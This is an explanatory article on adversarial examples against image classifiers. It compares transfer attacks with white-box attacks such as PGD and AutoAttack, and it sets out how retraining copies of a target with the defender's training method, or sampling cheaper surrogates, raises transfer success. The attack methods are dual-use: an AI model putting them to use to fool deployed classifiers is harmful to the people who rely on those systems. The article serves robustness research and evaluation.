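# How close transferable adversarial attacks come to white-box attacks when the attacker knows how the target was trained

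## Adversarial examples and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues describe such a network as a chain of functions called layers, each of which uses numbers called weights to transform the output of the layer before it. The last layer gives a probability for every class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. To set the weights, a developer runs a training algorithm on many labelled pictures. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

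Most research on attacking classifiers uses two public collections of pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and in colour. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Developers usually resize ImageNet pictures to 224 by 224 pixels.

An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so slightly that a person still sees the original subject but a classifier gets it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Research on attacks against neural networks accelerated in 2013, when two groups independently showed how to find such alterations with the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. An attacker who keeps changing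 the pixels in the direction that raises the loss soon reaches a picture that the network misclassifies. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and the rest of the subject concerns what an attacker can do without them.

### Budgets, goals and success rates

An attacker with no limits could swap in a different picture, so researchers cap the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For images, they usually measure the change in the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses the budgets from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers, which are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise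 or lower each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

The attacker looks for a picture x′ that maximizes the loss L(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x denotes the original picture, y its correct label and θ the weights.

Other norms measure the overall Euclidean size of the change or count the altered pixels, and a budget in one norm does not convert simply into a budget in another. None of the norms closely matches how similar two images look to people. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, knew of no formula that measures this accurately. The argument for keeping the simple budget is that it makes experiments exact. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*,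 add that a classifier that fails under this budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though passing is much weaker evidence that it is robust.

Attackers may also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Fenaux and colleagues run only untargeted attacks and Ge and colleagues only targeted ones, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

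The success rate is the share of attacked pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Some researchers count every test picture, including those the classifier already got wrong without an attack, while others count only pictures it originally got right. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, twelve undefended CIFAR-10 models (trained only on ordinary pictures) were right on an average of 94% of unaltered test pictures, and 66 defended models on about 88%. Many defended models are adversarially trained, meaning that their developers included correctly labelled attacked pictures in the training data. If every picture counts, an attack that changes nothing has an average success rate of 6% against the undefended models and about 12% against the defended ones.

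Counting success over all pictures, rather than only those the classifier originally got right, hardly affects a comparison of two attacks on the same classifier. If a white-box attack beats a transfer attack by 10 points on the originally correct pictures, and the classifier's ordinary error is 12%, the gap over all pictures is 8.8 points, because the already-wrong pictures count as successes for both attacks. Two different classifiers can have different ordinary errors, so attack success rates over all pictures can differ by several points even when the attacks are equally effective. Robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack, is 100% minus the success rate over all pictures.

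### What the attacker can see

The target is the classifier the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights, so they can compute the gradient directly and test an adversarial example before using it. This is the worst case for the defender, and researchers compare other attacks with it.

In a query-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the target's weights but can submit images and see the outputs. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two classes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

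A transfer attack uses neither the target's weights nor queries to it. The attacker trains or downloads another classifier, the surrogate, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the altered picture to the target, hoping it will work there too. Fenaux and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the three threats because companies guard their weights and can limit the rate of queries, while a transfer attacker sends the target only one input, the altered picture.

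The attacker collects labelled pictures like those the defender used, trains a surrogate on them (or several, and attacks them together), and solves the same maximisation as before with the surrogate's weights in place of θ. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) describe a white-box attacker as knowing the data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the weights. A transfer attacker replaces whatever is unknown with an estimate, marked with a hat, such as D̂, f̂ or ŵ. The paper's analysis also suggests why better estimates should help. An attack transfers more readily when the gradients of the surrogate and target point in similar directions, so a surrogate that resembles the target more closely should work better.

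Some attacks combine transfer with queries to the target. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on synthetic images that they had sent to the target for labeling. The target, an online classifier run by MetaMind, then misclassified 84% of the images they altered using the surrogate. Because the surrogate's training depended on these queries, the result does not show what an attacker can do with training knowledge alone.

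### Four categories of knowledge

The term "transfer attack" covers attackers ranging from one who knows only that the target sorts photographs to one who has the defender's code. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) set out to describe that range precisely. Their description centres on the training function, which they define as representing the algorithm that the defender used to generate the target. Its inputs are the algorithm's settings and whatever else training requires.

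They sort everything that an attacker might know into four categories.

- *Model* information is the weights, the exact architecture (the arrangement of layers), a list of possible architectures that includes the right one, or query access to the target's scores or labels.
- *Data* information is the training set itself, other pictures from the same distribution, or unrelated pictures.
- *Training* information is the training function, or some fact about it, such as which loss it minimises.
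- *Defence* information concerns protective measures: the full mechanism with its parameters, the mechanism alone, or a list of candidates.

Adversarial training belongs partly to each of the last two categories. It adds no extra components at inference time, so an attacker who has the training function already has the defence.

Within each category, Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank sources of information by a relation they call domination. In the basic case, one source dominates another if a feasible computation turns the first into the second. Weights dominate scores, because anyone with the weights can run the network to get its scores. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Labels do not dominate scores, because two networks can give every picture the same label but differ in some of their scores. Scores do not dominate weights either, because a finite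 number of outputs from a nonlinear network does not in general determine its weights.

Under a second rule, knowing an exact fact ranks above having a list of possibilities that contains it. An attacker who knows only that the defender minimised the cross-entropy loss (the standard one for classifiers) has, in effect, the enormous set of all training functions that do so, without knowing which one the defender used. The ranking is cruder for data. Having two sets of pictures ranks above having only one of them, but having the actual training set does not rank above having fresh pictures from the same source.

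This ordering shows which information an attacker can derive from other information. It does not measure how much an attacker's success rate falls without, for example, knowledge of the architecture. For numbers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum use published results, from which they conclude that the best transfer attack on CIFAR-10 comes within about seven percentage points of the best white-box attack. The ordering also compares information only within each category, so no diagram relates training information to weights, the relation that matters most here.

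### What the seed hides

Suppose that the attacker knows the architecture, the training data and the training function. What is still hidden? Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, give the answer in one line of notation:

h ← train(H, X, Y, r)

Here h is the trained target, H the architecture, X and Y the training pictures and their labels, and r the randomness the algorithm uses. Their white-box attacker knows everything in the line. Their "non-interactive black-box" attacker knows train and H and can draw pictures from the same distribution, but never learns r or h. In their experiments, they also let the attacker use the target's exact training set, which leaves only r and h unknown.

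*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the main places where the randomness r, or seed, enters training: the initial weights, the order in which the algorithm processes the pictures, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures to add variety. A pseudo-random generator usually supplies all of this randomness, and one short starting number determines its whole output.

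If the attacker also has the seed, one more run of the training function on the same data should return h. The training function, data and seed together therefore dominate the weights.

Hardware complicates this because computers round after each addition, so a long sum comes out slightly differently when the order of its terms changes. Graphics processors (GPUs) split sums into many parts, whose order can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny, but training magnifies them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) tested repeated runs with every source of randomness in the algorithm fixed. On an ordinary processor, the runs agreed on every prediction. On a GPU, the weights drifted apart within 100 steps,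 and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of pictures. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) also reports that training on a GPU with the same seeds produced different models.

Developers can remove most of this if they want to. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports that switching off the variable behaviour of one widely used GPU library reduces speed by roughly 15%. By 2026 even very large training runs could be deterministic. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trains the language model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. Training that is repeatable on one machine may still give a different result on another, because exact agreement generally fails across types of GPU and versions of the software, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes. *OPEN-1B*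 (2026) solved this problem too, for a language model whose training steps outsiders can recheck on several kinds of ordinary hardware.

An attacker who knows the seed can reproduce the target's weights by rerunning the training only if they also have the defender's hardware and software, or if the defender trained with reproducible arithmetic. The attacker can then run white-box attacks. Otherwise, the rerun produces a related model with different weights.

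Fenaux and colleagues suggest thinking of training as drawing one model at random from a distribution of possible models. An attacker who has the training function and the data but not the seed can draw more models from the same distribution by retraining with different seeds, as many times as money allows, but can't know which model the defender drew. The gap, white-box success minus transfer success on the same target, images and budget, then measures how much having the target's exact weights helps the attacker. If models trained with different seeds share most of their weaknesses, the gap will be small and keeping the weights secret will protect very little. Real attackers usually lack more than the seed. They may have the wrong architecture, similar but not identical data, or a guess at the settings, and each missing piece can widen the gap further.

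Ge and colleagues used the term "translucent-box" for an attacker who knows the training process but not the parameters. They objected to calling this a black-box attack, partly because the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, and partly because training surrogates is a different activity from sending thousands of queries. The term did not become standard. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between full and minimal knowledge, and "black-box" still has several meanings, as the definitions below show.

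| Term | Weights | Training method | Data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Tramèr and colleagues) | Known | Known, with seed | Exact training set | Unnecessary |
| Translucent-box (Ge and colleagues) | Hidden | Known | Distribution known | None |
| Non-interactive black-box (Tramèr and colleagues) | Hidden | Known | Can sample the distribution | None |
| Interactive black-box (Tramèr and colleagues) | Hidden | Known | Can sample the distribution | Allowed |
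| Black-box (Demontis and colleagues) | Hidden | Unknown | Similar data, collected separately | None |
| Black-box evasion (NIST) | Hidden | Unknown | Unknown | Allowed |

The attackers in the third and fifth rows have very different advantages, even though neither sends a query and the success rate of either can be called "black-box".

### Why security practice assumes that methods leak

Assuming that the attacker knows the defender's whole training procedure follows standard practice in security engineering. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this practice to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained the system. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

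Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can help, because an attacker must work out how it operates before looking for flaws. But they object to relying on secrecy. A defender whose main protection is secrecy has little left once the secret is out, may feel safer than they are, and loses the help of outsiders who would have found the flaws before attackers did.

There are particular reasons to expect details of a classifier to leak. Ge and colleagues point out that academic papers generally describe the architecture, the training process, the defence and the exact dataset. Carlini and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to assume a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a compelling threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training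 algorithm and query the model. A pure transfer attacker does not query the target, so even a well-informed one is weaker than that minimum.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret, provided that it is a key and not the design. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) presents a classifier defence with a public algorithm and a secret key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace such a secret efficiently after a leak, and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. The seed and the weights that follow from it only partly meet these conditions. A new seed is easy to choose, but replacing the weights takes a complete training run. Fenaux and Kerschbaum note that attackers can already approximate a model's weights by querying it, even if they cannot recover them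 exactly.

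## How strong white-box attacks are

An attacker who has the target's weights still has to find a change to the image that fools the target. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives too many combinations to try them all. White-box attacks use the gradient to guide the search, and some search much better than others.

### Projected gradient descent

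The best-known method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues applied to neural networks in work published in 2018. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use it as their worked example. In its usual form, one step is

x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y))]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, ∇L is the gradient, and α is the step size. The attacker repeats four operations:

1. Run the current picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label y.
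2. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, which has one number for each pixel value. A positive number means that raising the value would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the signs of these numbers, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project, which means pulling back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid range.

The attacker discards the size of the gradient because the l-infinity budget limits each value separately, so changing one value by less doesn't allow larger changes to the others.

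*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings of 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The projection keeps each colour value within that budget, so a value that starts at 100 must end between 92 and 108. Without it, a value could drift by 40/255, five times the budget. Small steps help because the gradient changes as the picture changes, and the attacker can adjust the direction of the next step.

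PGD climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be high enough to change the label. Attackers therefore restart PGD from different random points inside the budget and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label. Extra restarts can raise the success rate but never lower it, and each takes as much computation as the first run.

An attack's strength also depends on the loss it uses. The standard cross-entropy loss becomes almost flat when the network is very confident in the correct class. For example, if the correct class's logit (its raw score before the network computes probabilities) is 20 higher than each of the other nine, the loss is about 0.00000002. A computer may round the loss and its gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

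A margin loss avoids this by working on the logits directly. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the classifier is right as long as it stays positive. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the version due to Carlini and Wagner, which the attacker tries to minimise:

max(Z(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} Z(x′)_i, 0)

Z(x′) are the logits of the altered picture, and the expression reaches zero once a wrong class's logit equals the correct class's. Li and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, as 51.53% under ordinary PGD and 50.57% under a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same number and size of steps.

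### AutoAttack and its successors

All these choices gave researchers who tested their own defences many ways to run a weak attack by accident. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which fixes the choices in advance. It combines four attacks:

- *APGD-CE* is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and resumes from the best picture found so far.
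- *Targeted APGD-DLR* uses the same step rule with a margin loss divided by the spread among the largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 can flatten the cross-entropy loss but leaves this ratio unchanged. The attack aims at several wrong classes in turn, and any wrong answer counts.
- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. At each step it treats the boundary between classes as flat, estimates the nearest point on it, and moves there while staying close to the original picture.
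- *Square* uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that hurt the correct class's score, so it can still work where gradients are useless.

The target keeps credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail on it.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes Croce and Hein's description of AutoAttack as "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent", and reports that they tested more than 50 models with it. In almost every case, they found less robustness than the original publications had reported. A fixed test also lets readers compare defences from different laboratories, which is the purpose of RobustBench. Its maintainers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches work. They use AutoAttack as the standard test and also accept results from adaptive attacks, which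 researchers design around one defence. Adaptive attacks can be stronger, but they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

The choice of white-box attack can change measured robust accuracy by several points. Li and colleagues tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found robust accuracy 3 to 5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores for 21 robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 pictures. Even with 100 steps, PGD left accuracy 1 to 6 points higher than AutoAttack did, although the models' rankings were almost identical under the two attacks. A study that compares transfer with PGD alone could therefore understate the gap by several points, which is serious when the gap is about seven points.

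Two attacks from 2022 try to improve on AutoAttack's search. Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) starts from directions that worked on earlier pictures rather than from random ones. As the run goes on, it also drops the pictures that look hardest to break and uses the remaining steps on the others. Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) chooses each step by combining the current gradient with the previous direction, a technique from numerical optimisation. The search then covers a wider area and is less likely to settle on the nearest peak of the loss. Both attacks need the target's weights and loss function, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum use them for white-box comparison on defended models.

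### What the best attacks achieve

Undefended models have essentially no resistance to white-box attacks. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 that classified 95.28% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. PGD cut its accuracy to 0.01%, and AutoAttack cut it to zero. The accuracy of the undefended model on RobustBench, a larger network, also falls to zero.

On undefended ImageNet models, the white-box attacks in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey average between 95.6% and 100% success, using different norms and perturbation budgets. Some of the shortfall from 100% may come from attacks designed to transfer. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes one such technique, input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. Its inventors found that it raised success on other models but lowered white-box success. A fair white-box figure should therefore come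 from an attack built for white-box use.

Adversarial training makes white-box attacks much less successful. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best result rose to 59.53% with work published in 2019, 65.87% in 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. The leader in 2026 is a 2024 model with 73.71%, whose training data included 300 million added synthetic images.

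The table no longer includes all of the best results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July that the table's newest model dated from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with a model that is not in the table. The gap is larger on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* gives 62.12% for the top RobustBench entry at a budget of 4/255, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack. That model had a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images from the web.

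The table below converts robust accuracy into white-box success, first over all pictures and then over only those the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success, all pictures | Success, originally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' model (RobustBench) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 55.96% | 49.5% |
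| CIFAR-10, 2026 leader (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% | 25.03% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet, top RobustBench entry (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 37.88% | 21.2% |

These figures limit how large the gap can be. The 2026 leader on CIFAR-10 gets 6.32% of pictures wrong with no attack and 26.29% wrong under AutoAttack. A transfer attack that caused no additional errors would trail AutoAttack by only 20 points on this model and by almost 95 on the undefended model. A gap of seven points is therefore small for an undefended target, but on the strongest defended models it is about a third of the error the white-box attack adds.

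### Why a white-box score is only a lower bound

Each successful attack proves that some change within the budget fools the target, but an attack can also fail because its search missed such a change. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible attack could achieve, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

For one model in the CIFAR-10 table, AutoAttack is nearly as strong as any attack within the budget can be. It lowers the model's accuracy to 32.64%, and the model's developers proved that no such attack can lower it below 32.24%, so a perfect attack could fool the model on at most another 0.4% of the pictures. But this model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the leading models have no such proof.

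There is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the best possible attack on ordinary adversarially trained models, because later or additional attacks barely lower robust accuracy further. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the top model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. On CIFAR-10, a further attack called MultiTargeted lowered the scores of several entries by at most 0.13 points.

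AutoAttack is less reliable on models with unusual components. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the model's weaknesses, a problem known as gradient masking. It may round values inside the network, so that small changes to the input have either no effect or a sudden large one. Or it may add randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time. PGD then makes little progress, and the model looks robust.

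Developers add the MeanSparse operator to a trained model to suppress small variations in the model's internal values. The best MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 ranked first with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Researchers then attacked it with BPDA, which replaces the MeanSparse operator with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The model's score fell to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. The top ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be too high.

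AutoAttack can overestimate accuracy by much more. The k-Winners-Take-All defence sets all but the strongest signals in each layer to zero, so the network's output jumps when different signals become the strongest. One model with this defence had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% under an evaluation that included 30 restarts of Square.

### When transfer beats white-box

Gradient masking can also make a transfer attack look stronger than a white-box attack. A surrogate without the masking component has useful gradients, and if it shares the target's weaknesses, images that fool it will often fool the target too.

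RobustBench records a case involving Stable Neural ODE, a defence built on an existing adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, the new model had a robust accuracy of 71.28%, against 66.58% for the original network, so the defence appeared to add almost five points. Evaluators then ran APGD on the original network and transferred the resulting pictures to the new model. Together with AutoAttack, these pictures lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's. The transfer attack succeeded on about 7% of the test set where AutoAttack had failed, even though AutoAttack had full access to the weights.

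A white-box attacker can train or download the same surrogate as a transfer attacker and send the target the same altered pictures, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best transfer attack. If a study reports that the transfer attack did better, its white-box attack was too weak. The evaluators should count every picture on which either attack succeeded, treat that total as the new lower bound on white-box success, and look for the component that is hiding the gradient. They cannot measure the gap between transfer and white-box attacks until they have a white-box attack that gets around that component.

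Milder masking is harder to notice. If it lowers the white-box attack's success rate by five points but leaves it ahead of the transfer attack, the measured gap is five points too small but still looks plausible. Weakening the transfer attack makes the gap look too large instead. Jiang and Chen found that input diversity, which many transfer attacks use by default, lowered the success rate of attacks from one adversarially trained ImageNet surrogate by an average of 10.3 points against four undefended targets. Anyone who used that setting would have overestimated the gap by the same amount.

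## Retraining the target to attack it

An attacker who lacks only the seed can run the training function again on the same data. Each run with a new seed produces a retrained copy that has about the same accuracy as the target but different weights. The attacker then looks for one altered picture that fools all the copies.

With K copies whose weights are θ₁ to θ_K, the attacker solves

maximise (1/K) · [L(θ₁, x′, y) + … + L(θ_K, x′, y)] subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

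The attacker solves the white-box problem with the average loss of the copies in place of the target's loss. The only change to PGD is that, at each step, the attacker computes the gradient on every copy, averages the gradients, and moves the input in the direction given by the signs of the average.

Training the copies takes most of the compute. Using all K copies also makes each step of the attack take K times as long as it would with one, but an attacker can avoid this by using a single copy at each step and switching to another for the next, which averages over the copies across the whole run.

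### Why the attacker averages

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain what the average represents. Their attacker knows the target's architecture, training set and weight decay (a training setting that discourages large weights), but doesn't know its weights and can't query it. Like Fenaux and colleagues, they treat the target as a random draw from the models training could have produced. The best picture to send is therefore the one that gives the correct class the lowest expected probability over those models.

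Nobody can compute that expectation exactly for a neural network. But retrained copies are samples from the distribution, so averaging over K of them estimates the expectation, and the estimate improves as K grows. Gubri and colleagues argue that, with unlimited computing, independently trained copies would make the best possible surrogate for a target of known architecture, assuming that the copies use the target's optimiser and that the attack finds the best picture.

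An attack optimized against a single surrogate exploits any weakness it finds, including those that exist only because of that surrogate's random seed. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats surrogates as the attack's training data. It proves that if the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution as the targets, the gap between the attack's expected loss and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates. The paper's experiments use public models with many architectures, which it acknowledges do not meet this condition. Retrained copies of the target do meet it, as long as the attacker has the right training function and data.

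*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers the more usual case in which surrogates and targets come from different distributions. It bounds how badly an altered picture can do against the targets, on average. The bound depends on how well the picture does against the surrogates, how sharply the surrogates' loss changes around it, and how much the two distributions of models differ. The difference between distributions is zero for an attacker who retrains with the defender's own training function, but the sharpness remains and matters a great deal in practice.

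None of this makes the transfer attack as good as a white-box attack, even with unlimited copies. A transfer attacker must choose one picture before knowing which model the defender has, while a white-box attacker chooses afterwards. If E denotes the average over all models that the training function can produce, then

max over x′ of E[L(θ, x′, y)] ≤ E[max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y)]

The left side is the best a transfer attacker can do, and the right side is what white-box attackers achieve on average. The difference is the extra loss a transfer attacker cannot achieve, no matter how many copies it trains.

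### A linear example

An invented example shows how large this difference might be. Suppose each model's loss rises linearly as the picture changes, so its gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Suppose also that the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, which makes the arithmetic simpler than an l-infinity limit would.

The target's gradient is m + e, where m is common to every model the training function produces and e is noise from the target's seed. The gradient of copy k is m + e_k, where e_k is noise from that copy's seed. Suppose m has length 1, each noise vector has length s, and all these vectors are orthogonal, as independent random vectors with thousands of dimensions very nearly are.

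A white-box attacker moves the picture a distance ε along m + e, which raises the target's loss by ε√(1 + s²). A transfer attacker averages the gradients of K copies. The average still contains all of m, but the noise vectors partly cancel and leave noise with a squared length of only s²/K. Moving a distance ε in that direction raises the target's loss by ε/√(1 + s²/K), because m is the only part that the average shares with the target. The share of the white-box gain that the transfer attacker keeps is therefore

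1 / [√(1 + s²) · √(1 + s²/K)]

| Seed noise s² | 1 copy | 4 copies | 10 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 | 20% | 32% | 38% | 45% |

When the seed matters as much as everything else in training (s² = 1), one copy keeps half of the gain, three keep 61%, ten keep 67%, and no number can keep more than 71%. The limit exists because more copies reduce the surrogates' noise but not the target's, since the attacker has no information about e. Going from one copy to three provides more than half of the possible improvement over one copy.

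An attacker could estimate the limit from their own copies, without using the target. In this example, the cosine of the angle between two copies' gradients is 1/(1 + s²), and the limit is the square root of that cosine. If the cosine were 0.8, a large enough ensemble would keep about 89% of the white-box gain.

The formula is a special case of a result by Demontis and colleagues. They show that when the loss is linear and the budget Euclidean, the increase in loss from a transferred attack, as a fraction of the increase from a white-box attack, equals the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which they call gradient alignment. For an l-infinity budget, the attacker follows the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the formula changes slightly but the idea is the same. They trained surrogates and targets of many classifier types on separate sets of 5,900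 images of handwritten eights and nines. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error, and the correlation was statistically significant.

Loss gain doesn't translate directly into success rate, however, because a classifier changes its answer once the loss has risen far enough, and any further rise makes no difference. If a white-box attack can raise the loss by four times the amount needed, a transfer attack that keeps 50% of this gain still raises it by twice that amount, so both attacks succeed and the gap is zero. If the white-box attack can raise the loss by only 1.2 times the amount needed, a transfer attack that keeps 71% of the gain raises it by only 0.85 times that amount and fails. The same alignment between models can therefore produce almost no gap on an undefended target and a wide gap on one that white-box attacks only just defeat.

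Real networks are also far from linear, and the cosine at one point can poorly predict the outcome of an attack with many steps. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine of only about 0.006 between the gradients of different ImageNet models. In the linear example, an attack on one such model would keep less than 1% of the white-box gain against another. Yet their attacks on ensembles of three or four surrogates fooled four defended targets on 31% to 35% of pictures. Either a white-box attack on these models gains far more than it needs to fool them, or later steps find shared weaknesses that the measured gradients did not reveal.

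### Cheaper ways to sample models

Training ten copies takes ten times as much computing as training the target, which is a lot for a large classifier. To get several useful models from one training run instead, Gubri and colleagues used cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which divides the run into cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which changes the weights in large steps and moves them away from the previous solution towards another. The learning rate then falls, and in the last few epochs (passes over the data) of the cycle, the algorithm adds a little noise and saves the weights after each epoch.

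On ImageNet, the researchers ran five cycles of 45 epochs and saved three sets of weights in each. Depending on the attack, an ensemble needed 4.3 to 6.0 independently trained models to match the resulting surrogate against a target with the same architecture (ResNet-50). The fractions come from interpolating between whole numbers of models. Training that ensemble would have taken 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computing as training the surrogate.

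In a shorter comparison, the single model and cSGLD both had 135 epochs of training. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks built on the single model fooled the ResNet-50 target on 47.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and attacks built on the cSGLD models fooled it on 78.7%.

The study's CIFAR-10 experiments are closer to retraining in the strict sense, because the researchers trained the ordinary surrogates the same way as the targets. There, in l-infinity attacks with many steps, one cSGLD run was about as effective as three to four retrained copies.

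Two years later the same group found a method that needed even less computation and, on ImageNet, was much stronger. In *LGV* (short for "large geometric vicinity"), Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) start with one fully trained model and continue training it for ten epochs at a constant high learning rate, half the initial rate of the original training. This moves the weights away from the original solution and through a wider region of good solutions. The attacker saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 sets, then runs an ordinary attack that uses one randomly chosen set at each step. The original model took 130 epochs to train, so the extra training takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to train a second copy.

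They tested the method on eight public ImageNet models, using 2,000 images that all eight classified correctly. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 4/255 and ran for 50 steps. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50. The table gives success rates against the ResNet-50 target and three of the other models.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 45.3% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
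| The same model with random noise added to its weights at each step | 60.6% | 40.5% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| One model whose weights are the mean of the 40 saved sets | 84.9% | 63.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| All 40 saved sets, one per step | 95.4% | 85.5% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Against the target with the same architecture, success rose from 45.3% to 95.4%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised it to 97.1%. A white-box attack could succeed on at most 100% of these pictures, so it could do better by at most 4.6 points without momentum and 2.9 points with it. The attacker did not have the exact training function. The target came from a public software library and another research group had trained the surrogates, so they shared an architecture and a dataset but not necessarily every setting.

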